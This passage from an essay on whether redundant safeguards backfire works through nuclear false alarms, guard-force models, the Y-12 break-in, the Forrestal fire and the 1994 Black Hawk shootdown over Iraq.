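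After June, new instructions required the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors. NORAD replaced the imitation attack warning with an ordinary communications test message, so that a corrupted digit could no longer turn the test into an attack warning. A new display showed NORAD what it was transmitting, and an alarm sounded there whenever the system sent an actual missile warning. NORAD also added a cyclic redundancy check, which attaches digits calculated from a message's contents so that the receiving computer can detect whether the message changed in transit.

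Several of these remedies themselves added redundancy. GAO blamed the June failures partly on insufficient software checks on outgoing messages. Someone following Sagan would point out that the faulty warning began as a test message, which was itself a check. Both are right, because the old test message and the new cyclic check do similar jobs but fail differently. A corrupted test message could look like a Soviet attack, while a failed cyclic check would normally cause the system to reject a message. Rejection is safer when there is no attack, but wrongly rejecting a real warning would mean missing an attack.

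In its 1985 testimony to Congress, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, GAO said that false reports had continued after the changes, even though the warning system now had redundant systems to deal with possible failures. GAO also found that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts processed data differently, so the posts could reach different assessments of the same attack. Officers might then have only minutes to decide which one to believe.

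### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

The Soviet Union had also combined satellites with ground radars. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, its new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one intercontinental missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the infrared sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty at the satellite control centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm. The ground radars then detected no missiles.

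As in the American cases, the second kind of sensor contradicted the first. Reflected sunlight can look like a rocket's flame to an infrared detector, but it gives a radar nothing to track. But here Petrov had to report before the radars could help him, because radars on Soviet territory could not detect missiles until they had risen above the horizon, many minutes after launch. The radars supported his judgement only afterwards. In later interviews he said that a real attack would hardly have begun with five missiles and that he did not trust the new satellites. Much of this rests on his own recollection, and it is hard to know how his superiors would have responded if he had reported an attack.

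In January 1995, Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile launched from an American submarine, but Russia's satellites showed no sign of an attack from the American missile fields. Radar and satellites could each correct the other's errors, provided both were working.

By 2000 that condition was in doubt. Forden and colleagues warned that Russia's warning radars and satellites were breaking down and that this increased the risk of accidental nuclear war. Their concern supports redundancy, because a warning system with fewer parts would have been more dangerous. If Russia lost its satellites, an officer with a puzzling radar signal would have nothing to compare it with, and if it lost radar coverage, officers might be unable to rule out a reflection like the one in 1983.

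### How far these cases support Sagan

Official bodies disagreed about how serious the American alarms were. GAO wrote that false warnings from NORAD's computers had nearly caused an international crisis. Hart and Goldwater denied that the June incidents had brought the United States close to nuclear war, and said people in the system had correctly judged what the machines got wrong. According to Time's summary of a secret memo, Defence Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally produce misleading warnings, but that there was no chance anyone would take an irreversible step because of them. An article on the defence site Warrior Maven calls the claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, noting that nobody had ever called a missile attack conference, the highest of the three levels, which includes the president.

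That last fact supports the system's defenders. Hart and Goldwater count 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, or nearly two a week, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. In the same period there were only four threat assessment conferences. Two concerned real objects, a rocket body falling out of orbit and a Soviet training launch that seemed to be heading for the United States, and the other two followed the November simulation and the chip. The system filtered out many false indications before they led to a threat assessment conference.

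But people who constantly dismiss false alarms can also become slower to believe a true one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that came just after stray data, and noted an air of confusion even after everyone had agreed that the June warnings were false. They could not answer the question because the command posts had never faced such an attack.

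A record without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety when there have been few serious alarms. If the three NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, the Soviet one of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 had each carried a one-in-ten chance of leading to nuclear war, there would still have been a 59% chance that all five passed harmlessly. Brown's confidence may have been justified, but it had to rest on how the safeguards worked, because the record was too short to prove him right. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Sagan concludes that the organisations did worse than people knew at the time but better than anyone could reasonably have expected.

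The June 1980 alarms support Sagan's account of how backups can create false warnings more clearly than the Thule crash does. At NORAD, a faulty chip twice turned a safety check into an attack warning. The bomber at Thule might have been mistaken for an attack, but only if it had hit the station or set off one of its bombs. Sagan's critics have the better case on whether redundancy made the outcome more dangerous. During the NORAD alarms, people rejected the false warnings with the help of sensors that engineers had deliberately made different, and without those sensors the same mistakes would have been more dangerous. The troublesome backups had something in common with what they protected, since the bomber flew in the radar station's airspace and the safety check used the format of an attack message, while the satellites and radars had much less in common.

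Sensors of different kinds offer no protection, however, once the other side begins to react. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *20 mishaps that might have started a nuclear war* describes how one country could raise its readiness while checking a false alarm, the other could detect the change and take precautions, and the first could then treat those precautions as confirmation. Yale political scientist Paul Bracken, quoted by the Council for a Livable World, described the American and Soviet warning systems as tightly coupled, so that a disturbance in one part could grow as it spread. When SAC's bombers started their engines in June 1980, any Soviet sensor that detected them would have been accurate, and a second sensor of a different kind would have confirmed the detection.

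## More guards at nuclear sites

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed more guards to nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add still more. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security* says that doubling a plant's guard force would undeniably make the plant harder to sabotage. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan called extra guards the simplest and most tempting response to the threat, but warned that they could increase it. Unlike the radars and cables of a warning system, guards know about one another and may behave differently as their number grows.

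### How extra guards could weaken a site

A larger force is more likely to include someone who works for the attackers. Suppose one guard in 1,000 would help a thief or a terrorist. A force of 10 would then have about a 1% chance of including at least one such person, and a force of 100 about a 9.5% chance. Each added guard raises this risk, just as each added engine raises the risk of an explosion in Downer's aircraft with too many engines. Sagan classes the insider as a common-mode failure because one person who knows the patrols, locks and alarms may be able to defeat them all.

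Guards do commit such crimes. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. That figure doesn't show that guards are less honest than other employees, because it depends on how many employees were guards and what they had access to. Bunn and Sagan also describe the 1984 murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi. After death threats, officials posted extra guards at her residence to stop an attack from outside. Two of her guards then shot her. One was a newly added guard, as Sagan's argument would predict, but the other was a long-serving favourite who might have acted without him.

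Guards may also shirk when there are more of them. A guard who hears an odd noise may leave it to a colleague, or may see that nobody else seems worried and conclude that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call the second reaction pluralistic ignorance. Laboratory experiments have found that people do less when they share a duty, though a volunteer risks much less by slacking than an armed guard does.

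Sagan modeled shirking numerically, and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, restated the model in a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). In the model, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so two guards are 60% effective each and three are 45% effective each. If the force fails only when every guard fails, *n* guards of effectiveness *e* succeed with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Two guards therefore succeed with probability 1 − 0.4², or 84%, three with 83%, four with 76% and five with 56%. With six guards, the effectiveness of each guard and of the whole force is zero.

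Even on these assumptions, two guards protect the site better than one, and four still do slightly better than one. The force does worse than a single guard only when it reaches five.

Overcompensation comes mostly from managers, not guards. Managers who believe a site is well protected may start more hazardous projects or use existing facilities more heavily, which gives the guards more to protect. Security can then fall even if the guards and the attackers stay the same.

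### Bunn's reply

Bunn agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as machine parts that don't affect one another, and he added other reasons for concern. A site that needs more guards quickly may make its existing ones work longer hours, or hire new ones with weaker background checks and less training. It may also hold down pay to cover the cost, which makes guards feel less valued. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this was happening at some American nuclear power plants after 2001. These problems come mainly from expanding fast and cheaply, so a site could avoid many of them by expanding slowly.

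Bunn's main objection was that Sagan's result depends on subtracting a fixed 15 points. If each new guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the first addition does less damage than in Sagan's model, and each later addition takes away less than the one before. Bunn also tried a multiplier of 0.95, and a model in which guards at first make one another better. In that model, a lone guard at a large site is only 10% effective. Each addition multiplies individual effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten guards, and each one after that reduces it by 5%. The table gives the effectiveness of the whole force, calculated from these rules.

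| Guards | Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Grow, then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 14 | 0% | 74% | over 99% | over 99% |

With the 0.85 multiplier, the guard force's effectiveness peaks near 92% at five guards, then declines slowly, falling below that of a single guard only from the fourteenth guard on. With 0.95, it stays close to 100% over the whole range. Whether six guards, for example, help or hurt security therefore depends on a number that Sagan and Bunn both had to assume.

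Bunn thought multiplication more plausible because many sites around the world have large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people don't expect guards to become useless after the first handful. This is weak evidence because, as Sagan had pointed out, leaders have political reasons to add guards after a disaster, if only to show that they are doing something. Those reasons would produce large forces whether or not the extra guards helped.

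Bunn's argument that adding guards can make each one more effective is stronger. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they expected to be outgunned and saw no point in dying for nothing. More of them might stay and fight if the force were large enough to win. If so, a small force could be almost worthless, and the first few guards added to it would matter most.

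More guards also help against insiders. A two-person rule, under which nobody may do a critical task alone, requires enough people to put two at every post. American forces apply such a rule when handling nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Bunn also compared forces of five and twenty guards, each facing three attackers. If one guard changed sides, the force of five would be in serious trouble, but the force of twenty should be little affected.

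The comparison works for a gun battle, but it helps less against a guard who quietly steals material during a night shift, since he only has to avoid his colleagues' notice. Two-person rules address this danger, but they depend on the two people being independent, and Gandhi's assassins conspired. According to Bunn and Sagan, about a tenth of the crimes in one database involved several insiders. In Northern Ireland in 2004, a bank vault could be opened only by two managers together, so thieves kidnapped the families of both. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006), which argues that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy, divides related failures into those in which one failure causes the next and those with a common external cause. The kidnapping was an external cause, and requiring a third manager might not have helped, because the thieves could have threatened that manager's family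 too.

The critics also questioned whether guards are redundant at all. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security. In Ghaffarzadegan's summary, the objection is that one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. Any one of five guards may be able to raise the alarm, so they back one another up for that task. If it takes five to stop an attack, the fifth adds capacity, in the sense that Blanken and Lepore use for armoured divisions. Sagan's formula fits raising the alarm much better than stopping an attack.

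For the same reason, Bunn rejected using a single percentage to measure effectiveness. A force that reliably stops three attackers may be hopeless against ten. American regulators therefore specify a "design basis threat", the number and capabilities of attackers that a site must be able to defeat, and set it higher for weapons facilities than for power plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised the threat level for power plants in April 2003, but reportedly to far fewer attackers than the four teams of four or five who struck on 11 September. On this view, extra guards who add nothing against a small attack may still allow a site to defeat a larger one.

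None of this shows that Sagan's mechanisms do not exist, and Bunn acknowledged that Sagan had not recommended against hiring guards. Bunn concluded that nobody had published data on how effectiveness changes with the size of the guard force, and that the relationship might differ between sites and countries. The two men later worked together on the problem. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a recorded panel at Stanford University, Sagan recalled that their exchange had made them both realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed.

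### Simulating the guard force

Because they lacked measurements, some researchers used models. Ghaffarzadegan simulated two hazardous facilities that together need ten guards but have eight. Managers notice the shortage after a delay, then take another few months to hire more guards. If adding guards has no side effects, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

He then assumed that managers could properly supervise only ten guards. Above that number, infiltration becomes more likely, which strengthens the attackers. Managers respond to the falling security by hiring still more guards. Security rises at first, then falls before reaching its target. This failure largely disappears if managers expand their ability to supervise as the guard force grows.

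The effect is so strong because of the inputs to the 2007 version of the model. When the force grows from ten guards to twelve, the chance of infiltration per guard rises from 0.05% to 1%. Twelve guards then include an expected 0.12 infiltrators, but after a delay this raises the attackers' strength by 120% and the number of guards needed from ten to 22. Ghaffarzadegan had no data for estimating those numbers, and with milder ones the benefit of extra guards might easily outweigh the harm from infiltrators.

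Shirking alone did not make the simulated system backfire, but it wasted guards and worsened the infiltration problem because managers had to hire more people to get the same protection. This result, too, follows from an assumption, which is that each guard's effectiveness falls to 70% when the force is a fifth larger than necessary but never drops below 55%. If ten guards are needed, twelve do the work of only 8.4, and twenty do the work of eleven. Managers who keep hiring therefore eventually overcome the shirking, whereas in Sagan's model they would end up with six useless guards.

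Overcompensation alone did not reduce security in the model, because managers cut back on hazardous work when they saw that security was poor. But it kept the system close to the point where infiltration could overwhelm it. Even if the attackers were very weak at first, managers expanded hazardous work until the guards were only just sufficient. Ghaffarzadegan considered two hypotheses supported, but of these only the insider mechanism produced a collapse without help from the other mechanisms.

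### Why a watcher might slacken

Sagan and Ghaffarzadegan both assumed how much people shirk. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives this from each person's incentives. In Cheng's model, several people independently watch for an error, which occurs with probability *p*. If they all miss it, the system crashes and each person suffers a penalty *B*. Each person also dislikes effort, and lowering their chance of missing the error, *f*, takes more of it.

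A little more effort by one watcher matters only if there is an error and everyone else misses it. With *n* watchers making the same effort, the benefit of reducing *f* slightly is therefore *p* × *f*ⁿ⁻¹ × *B* per unit of reduction. Each watcher stops adding effort when this equals the marginal cost of reducing *f*. The benefit shrinks as *n* grows, so everyone makes less effort and *f* rises, which is known as the free-rider effect.

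Whether the system becomes less safe depends on how quickly the marginal cost falls as people relax. Multiplying both sides of the balance by *f* shows that the chance of a crash, *p* × *f*ⁿ, equals *f* times the marginal cost, divided by *B*. As watchers join and *f* rises, the system becomes safer if the marginal cost falls by more than 1% for each 1% rise in *f*, and less safe if it falls by less than 1%.

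Suppose, for example, that the marginal cost is a constant times a power of *f*, and that the constant is one tenth of *p* × *B*. The table shows the chance that everyone misses an error that has occurred.

| Marginal cost of effort proportional to | One watcher | Two watchers | Five watchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*^(−1/2) | 1.0% | 4.6% | 7.7% |
| *f*^(−1) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| *f*^(−2) | 32% | 22% | 15% |

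In the top row, near-perfect attention takes fairly little effort, so a watcher with no one else to rely on misses only one error in a hundred. With two watchers, each misses about 22%, and together they miss more than four times as many errors as one watcher alone. In the bottom row, perfect attention takes so much effort that even a lone watcher misses a third of errors. Adding watchers makes each less attentive there too, but not enough to cancel the benefit of having more of them. In this model, redundancy is therefore most likely to backfire where one responsible person would already have done the job well.

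The top row has two weaknesses. Its cost curve doesn't meet Cheng's assumption that perfect attention is infinitely costly. It also has another stable outcome, in which one watcher does all the work and the chance of a miss stays at 1.0%. A supervisor could encourage that outcome by naming one person as responsible, but it would be better to penalise each person's own misses rather than only the final crash. Each watcher would then have the same reason to pay attention as someone working alone, and only 0.01% of errors would get past both. This requires a way to discover individual misses, such as planting test errors.

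### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters cut through its fences and reached the building that held its highly enriched uranium. They hammered on the wall and poured blood on it.

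The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) describes how successive layers of security failed.

| Layer | What happened | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fence alarms | Went off, but nobody promptly sent an officer | Too many false alarms |
| Fixed camera | Had been out of service for about six months | Neglect, made tolerable by reliance on guards |
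| Movable camera | Showed the intruders, but its operator missed them | Use of a camera that the rules barred for this purpose unless locked in position |
| Officers in the building | One silenced an alarm without looking out; officers took the hammering for maintenance | Habit and poor communication, perhaps shirking |
| First officer to arrive | Noticed the protesters only when they came up to his vehicle to surrender | Poor performance by one person |
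| Federal oversight | Rated the site highly | Dependence on the contractors' own assessments |

The evidence is strongest for overcompensation. Managers could leave cameras broken because the plant had a "compensatory measure" of sending an officer to look if an alarm sounded where a camera was out. Federal officials told the inspectors that they could not make the contractor carry out repairs while such a measure was in place. Meanwhile, the guard contractor had ended nightly patrols inside the site and reduced roving patrols after headquarters told Y-12 to plan for less security money. Headquarters officials attributed the cut partly to new and better technology. The plant was thus relying on officers to cover for broken equipment while its budget assumed that better equipment would reduce the need for officers.

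The evidence for shirking is weaker. Several officers could have looked outside and didn't, as Sagan would expect, but the inspectors do not report that any of them had left the job to a colleague. False alarms could also explain why they didn't look. According to Bunn and Sagan, a new detection system produced ten times as many as its predecessor. If real intrusions were no more common than before, each alarm was only about a tenth as likely to be real, and even a guard working alone might have stopped checking. As for the hammering, officers said that maintenance crews often appeared at night without warning. Plant officials replied that the guard contractor helped approve such work, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts.

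Shirking may explain the managers' failures better than the guards'. Both the contractor and federal officials received a daily list of broken security equipment, and neither worked out the faults' combined effect. One company managed the cameras and alarms, and another managed the guards under a separate contract. Bunn and Sagan describe a clearer case from before the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood in Texas, in which an army psychiatrist killed 13 people. Two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism task force each believed the other was monitoring his messages to a suspected terrorist, and neither was.

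The inspectors found no insider, but the site's oversight had a common-mode failure. Site officials sent headquarters favourable quarterly reports based on the contractors' assessments of themselves, and headquarters based its own high ratings on those reports. A mistake by the contractors would therefore pass through all three apparent levels of checking. A separate federal review in May 2012 was also favourable, but it covered only the alarm system. The alarms did work on the night, so that review was accurate, but it gave little idea of whether anyone would respond to them.

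Much of the rest was neglect. Y-12 did not class cameras as critical equipment, although the Pantex weapons plant in Texas did. Routine tests checked only that a device was sending a signal, so nobody noticed the failure of a feature that would probably have revealed the intruders at once. Adding safeguards caused some of this neglect, because Y-12 was installing $85 million worth of new security technology without hiring more maintenance workers. The people who should have been repairing the old equipment were installing the new. None of Sagan's mechanisms covers this competition for labour, though any site that adds a safeguard without extra staff to maintain it could face the same problem.

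Y-12 is a poor test of whether more guards reduce security, because its guard force was about to shrink. The guard contractor planned to cut 70 jobs and cancelled the plan after the break-in. A patrol it had already eliminated might have met the protesters, which supports Bunn's view. But armed officers were already within earshot of the hammering, and more officers with the same habits might have made the same assumption.

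The fixes addressed how the security layers worked together as well as how many there were. Y-12 took steps to reduce false alarms, repaired cameras and added barriers, and the government put the guards and the equipment under the same contractor. Project On Government Oversight's *Break-In Reveals "Ineptitude" at Nuke Facility, Probe Finds* reports that one guard lost his job for allegedly not taking the situation seriously, which he denied, and that the guard force replaced at least three managers.

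### Measuring guards with mock attacks

Bunn suggested a way to measure how security changes with the number of guards. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks in which both sides carry equipment similar to laser-tag guns, and researchers could compare the results for guard forces of different sizes. Computer simulations alone would not settle the question. ASSESS, a program that sites use to plan their defences, predicts the outcomes of battles from records of small military engagements, and in its simulations extra guards always help. Its designers did not explicitly include shirking, although the records may reflect some of it.

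Mock attacks have their own bias, as Bunn recognised, because guards know when they are being tested and so are unlikely to doze or leave the work to others. A test can show how well alert guards fight but may miss the slackening that worried Sagan. Bunn recommended that independent teams design the exercises, because guard forces would be reluctant to consider that shirking might impair their performance.

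Y-12's history shows how much that independence matters. Until 2003, its guard contractor received top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. Bunn and Sagan recount that managers told officers up to three weeks in advance which buildings would be attacked and by how many people. Managers also swapped in their best-prepared officers and kept others armed and on standby, which could add six or seven defenders not normally available. Some participants said that defenders had also disabled their laser sensors so that nobody could "kill" them. A researcher using those results to study the effect of force size would have had the wrong number of guards and the wrong outcome.

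The problem persisted after the break-in. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reviewed an incident in which a federal inspector, riding in a guard official's patrol vehicle, found a test that officers were due to take the next day. Officials suspended the testing and rewrote the test.

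## Safeguards that relied on each other in the Forrestal fire and the Black Hawk shootdown

At Y-12, managers tolerated broken cameras because they counted on guards to cover for them. Safeguards against an accidental or mistaken shot can weaken in the same way if the people who maintain one of them count on another. Two American accidents look like examples, though the first probably owed more to haste than to misplaced trust. In 1967 a rocket fired by accident across the deck of the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal, although either of two safeguards should have stopped it. In 1994 American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq despite half a dozen safeguards, and nearly everyone involved was relying on someone else who lacked a vital piece of information.

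### Two barriers on the Forrestal

On the morning of 29 July 1967, the Forrestal was preparing to launch 24 aircraft in the Vietnam War. An F-4 Phantom fighter at the edge of the deck carried unguided five-inch Zuni rockets. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal Disaster, 29 July 1967*, several electrical malfunctions together ignited one rocket when the pilot switched from external power to the aircraft's own. The rocket flew across the deck and ruptured the fuel tank of an A-4 Skyhawk attack aircraft. The fire and the bomb explosions that followed killed 134 men and injured 161. Naval Safety Command's *TDNH USS Forrestal Fire 29JUL67* lists 21 aircraft destroyed and 40 damaged.

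The National Interest's *How a Tragic Fire Nearly Destroyed a U.S. Navy Aircraft Carrier* describes the two barriers, either of which should have made a power surge harmless. One was a safety pin in the firing mechanism that blocked current from reaching the rocket. Crews had instructions to leave it in until seconds before launch. The other was a gap in the circuit, which stayed open until crews plugged in the pigtail, a cable connecting the rocket launcher to the aircraft. They were supposed to do this "just before takeoff", which most people took to mean on the catapult, where a rocket that fired by accident would fly out to sea.

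Deck crews had relaxed both safeguards. They pulled pins early to keep up with a frantic launch schedule, and they plugged in pigtails while aircraft were still parked. According to In Compliance Magazine, a trade publication, one weapons loader did both to the Phantom at 10:45, before its engines had started and seven minutes before the fire. The pilot was already in the cockpit and did not know that the pin was out.

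This was overcompensation only if someone pulled the pin because he trusted the open circuit, or closed the circuit because he trusted the pin. That reasoning could explain how each shortcut became a habit, especially if different people started them. It poorly explains what happened to the Phantom if one man removed both barriers, because he could not have been relying on a pin he had just pulled or an open circuit he was about to close. The National Interest gives a simpler explanation, that the shortcuts saved time.

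The Navy's investigators cited errors in the rocket's safety checks but held nobody aboard directly responsible, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Forrestal (CVA-59)*. That finding does not show that anyone relaxed one barrier because of the other, so overcompensation is unproven.

Time pressure is better understood as a common cause of both shortcuts. Crews in a hurry would tend to take both on the same aircraft, removing both barriers at once. A second pin might have added little protection, because the same hurried crew would probably have pulled it too.

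### Backups for fighting the fire

Once the rocket had fired, the ship depended on its firefighting equipment. *The Impact of the USS Forrestal’s 1967 Fire on United States* describes the findings of a board of investigation under Rear Admiral Forsyth Massey, which read about 1,900 statements from 136 people and studied film of the launch from a camera on deck. A bomb fell from the damaged Skyhawk into burning fuel and exploded 94 seconds after the fire began, killing 27 men who were fighting it. A second bomb exploded nine seconds later and spread the fire to ten more aircraft.

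The ship's many hoses and foam stations provided less redundancy than their number suggests. Flames engulfed many of the hoses on the port side before anyone could use them. The investigators later tested ten foam stations without warning the crew. Seven took 30 to 45 seconds to produce foam, one took 17 seconds, one took four minutes, and one produced none. The station that produced none had a hidden failure of a kind that regular testing easily finds.

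The foam stations also had different controls, and at least one started late because sailors did not know how to work it. Because the stations differed mainly in how people operated them, a sailor who had learned one could not always run another, and the same fire could still reach them all. Massey's board recommended identical controls.

The board also recommended more fire training for the air wing, the squadrons that joined the ship for each deployment. Air wing members made up nearly 40% of the people aboard and worked closest to the danger, but many could not take over from the trained firefighters who died in the first explosion. Better training would not have prevented that explosion. The board concluded that no crew, however skilled, could have put out the fire within 94 seconds with the equipment on board.

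### Twenty-six deaths over Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States and its allies protected Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel. On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters flew into this no-fly zone carrying American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish representatives. An Air Force AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks and directs other aircraft, was on duty over Turkey.

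About an hour after the helicopters, two F-15 fighters entered the zone to search it for hostile aircraft. Their radar found slow, low-flying targets that the pilots could not identify electronically. The pilots flew past to identify them by sight, and the lead pilot mistook the helicopters for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. Each F-15 fired one missile, and all 26 people in the helicopters died.

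GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviews the Air Force's investigation. An official involved in the inquiries told GAO that over 130 separate mistakes had contributed to the shootdown. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, traces how those mistakes interacted. The table combines the two accounts.

| Who | What they relied on | What was wrong |
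|---|---|---|
| Task force commander | Every squadron having the helicopters' schedule | The F-15 squadron did not have it |
| F-15 pilots | AWACS crew to mention any friendly helicopters | Nobody mentioned them |
| Controller in touch with the helicopters | Helicopters to stay near the zone's border | They were flying deep into Iraq |
| Surveillance staff and other controllers | Each other to identify unknown aircraft | Neither group accepted the duty |
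| Senior officer aboard the AWACS | Pilots to ask before attacking | They did not ask |
| Lead pilot | Wingman to confirm that the helicopters were Iraqi | He had confirmed only that he saw two |

### A missing schedule and a rule with an exception

The daily flying order listed helicopter flights "as required", without times, because the Army's missions changed from day to day. The task force commander was responsible for coordinating helicopters and fighters, but he did not realise that the F-15 pilots lacked the helicopter schedule. He flew F-16s and attended that squadron's briefings, where pilots did receive it. Leveson and colleagues explain that the F-16 squadron's leader had made a special effort to get the schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. The F-15s did not fly such missions, and their leader had not made the same effort.

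The F-16 leader's initiative made his own pilots safer but hid the fault from the commander, who was best placed to correct it. The commander saw only the squadron whose leader had already made up for the missing information. He had also flown as a passenger on the helicopters and concluded that the AWACS crews tracked them well.

A standing order barred allied aircraft from the zone until fighters had searched it. The helicopters were exempt because they often flew to Zakhu, a town just inside the border, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots. The rule made their mistake more likely because it gave them good reason to think any aircraft already in the zone was hostile, and the more they trusted the rule, the surer they would be.

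The F-15 pilots and the helicopter crews could not talk to each other either. The F-15s had radios that resisted jamming, while the helicopters had an older kind. Officers had told the task force commander that, as a safety measure, the helicopters would stay on the frequency for flights to and from the zone. The F-15 pilots had orders to switch to ordinary radio mode for several types of aircraft with older radios, but the orders did not list Black Hawks. The helicopter crews therefore never heard the fighter pilots discussing them. Six months earlier, according to testimony that Leveson and colleagues cite, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking radar on to them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. New radios arrived only after the shootdown.

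### Repeated questions to the same transponder

The F-15s could also identify aircraft electronically through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The fighter transmits a signal, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The system had several modes, which on paper were redundant checks. Mode I gave a general identification, Mode II identified a particular aircraft, and Mode IV used encrypted codes to give a more certain answer.

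The helicopters were transmitting a Mode I code meant for use outside the zone. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO they routinely did this and nobody had corrected them. The head of the Air Force's investigation board blamed the wrong code for the lack of a reply. GAO disagreed, citing a later Air Force analysis. At the settings the lead pilot said he had used in some attempts, his F-15 should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. The AWACS was receiving both kinds of reply from the helicopters during the same period.

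Mode IV is harder to explain. The lead pilot saw a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing, and he later dismissed the reply as an anomaly. Tests showed that the wingman's equipment could not display Mode IV signals, but found no fault in the lead aircraft that would explain why the reply stopped. The helicopters were also sending the correct Mode II codes, and the airspace order named Modes II and IV as the main means of identification. Before take-off, however, the lead pilot had told his wingman that they would use Modes I and IV, so they had not planned to use the working Mode II check.

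In Leveson and colleagues' account, the lead pilot tried Mode I, then Mode IV, then both again, and finally Mode I once more before firing. Repeating the query would add almost no evidence if the failures came from a fault that lasts from one query to the next, such as a wrong code or a faulty receiver. If a friendly helicopter failed to answer one query in ten, and each failure were independent, it would fail to answer all five in only one encounter in 100,000. That rate would rise to one in ten if a lasting fault caused all the failures.

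A missing IFF reply also doesn't show that an aircraft is hostile. IFF can identify friends, but an aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

### Controllers waiting for one another

The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had entered the zone. The enroute controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another controller handled aircraft inside it. Over time, crews had stopped handing helicopters over to the second controller. The helicopters normally stayed near the border, so two handovers on each short trip probably seemed a waste of effort. This practice became dangerous on 14 April, when the Black Hawks flew towards Irbil, a city deep in the zone. Their crews gave the enroute controller a code word for the destination, but he did not know what it meant and did not look it up.

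Mountains then blocked the helicopters' signals, and a helicopter symbol remained on the AWACS screens, attached to no aircraft. The surveillance officer put an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about it, but the senior director did not respond and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. The crew later removed the symbol. At his court martial, which acquitted him, the senior director said the crew had assumed that the helicopter had landed and did not want to send commanders on the ground an inaccurate picture. Removing the symbol avoided showing a helicopter where there was none, but it caused a worse error by omitting helicopters that were still flying. A symbol marked "last known position" would have avoided both errors.

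When the F-15 pilots first reported a contact, the AWACS crew replied that they saw nothing there. After the second report, the enroute controller said he had a radar return there, but he did not suggest that it might be friendly.

The Air Force had foreseen that a new crew might not know how things worked locally, so it put experienced instructors aboard to watch over them. This crew was on its first day together and had completed one simulator session, with some members missing, instead of the required two. One instructor was taking a break in the galley, and the other was reading and napping in the rest area. Both groups may have been less alert because the instructors relied on a qualified crew and the crew relied on the instructors. This would be shirking, but nobody has established that it was the reason.

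A more revealing case of people waiting for each other involved the fighter pilots and the Airborne Command Element, a senior officer aboard the AWACS with the authority to stop an attack. Pilots had orders to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to him. These two did not, but he had overheard them and knew about the interception. He testified, according to GAO, that he did not intervene because he thought the pilots were not yet committed to attacking and because he was considering whether Iraq had set a trap. The investigation board concluded that the pilots had reason to believe he was listening. He may therefore have misread their silence as a sign that they were not about to fire, while they may have misread his as a sign that he had no objection.

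The same safeguard had worked a week earlier. The officer then in that role heard F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft. He had worked out that it was outside the zone, so he told them to stop. When they did not answer several calls, he ordered them back to their patrol point or their base, and they went to the patrol point. The pilots complained about his interference, but the director of air operations supported him and told the F-15 squadron's representative that the officer's word was final. The incident is good evidence that a second person can prevent a bad shot if he has the right information and speaks up. However, GAO cautions that nobody can say whether a direct call to the command officer on 14 April would have changed the outcome.

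### One identification by two pilots

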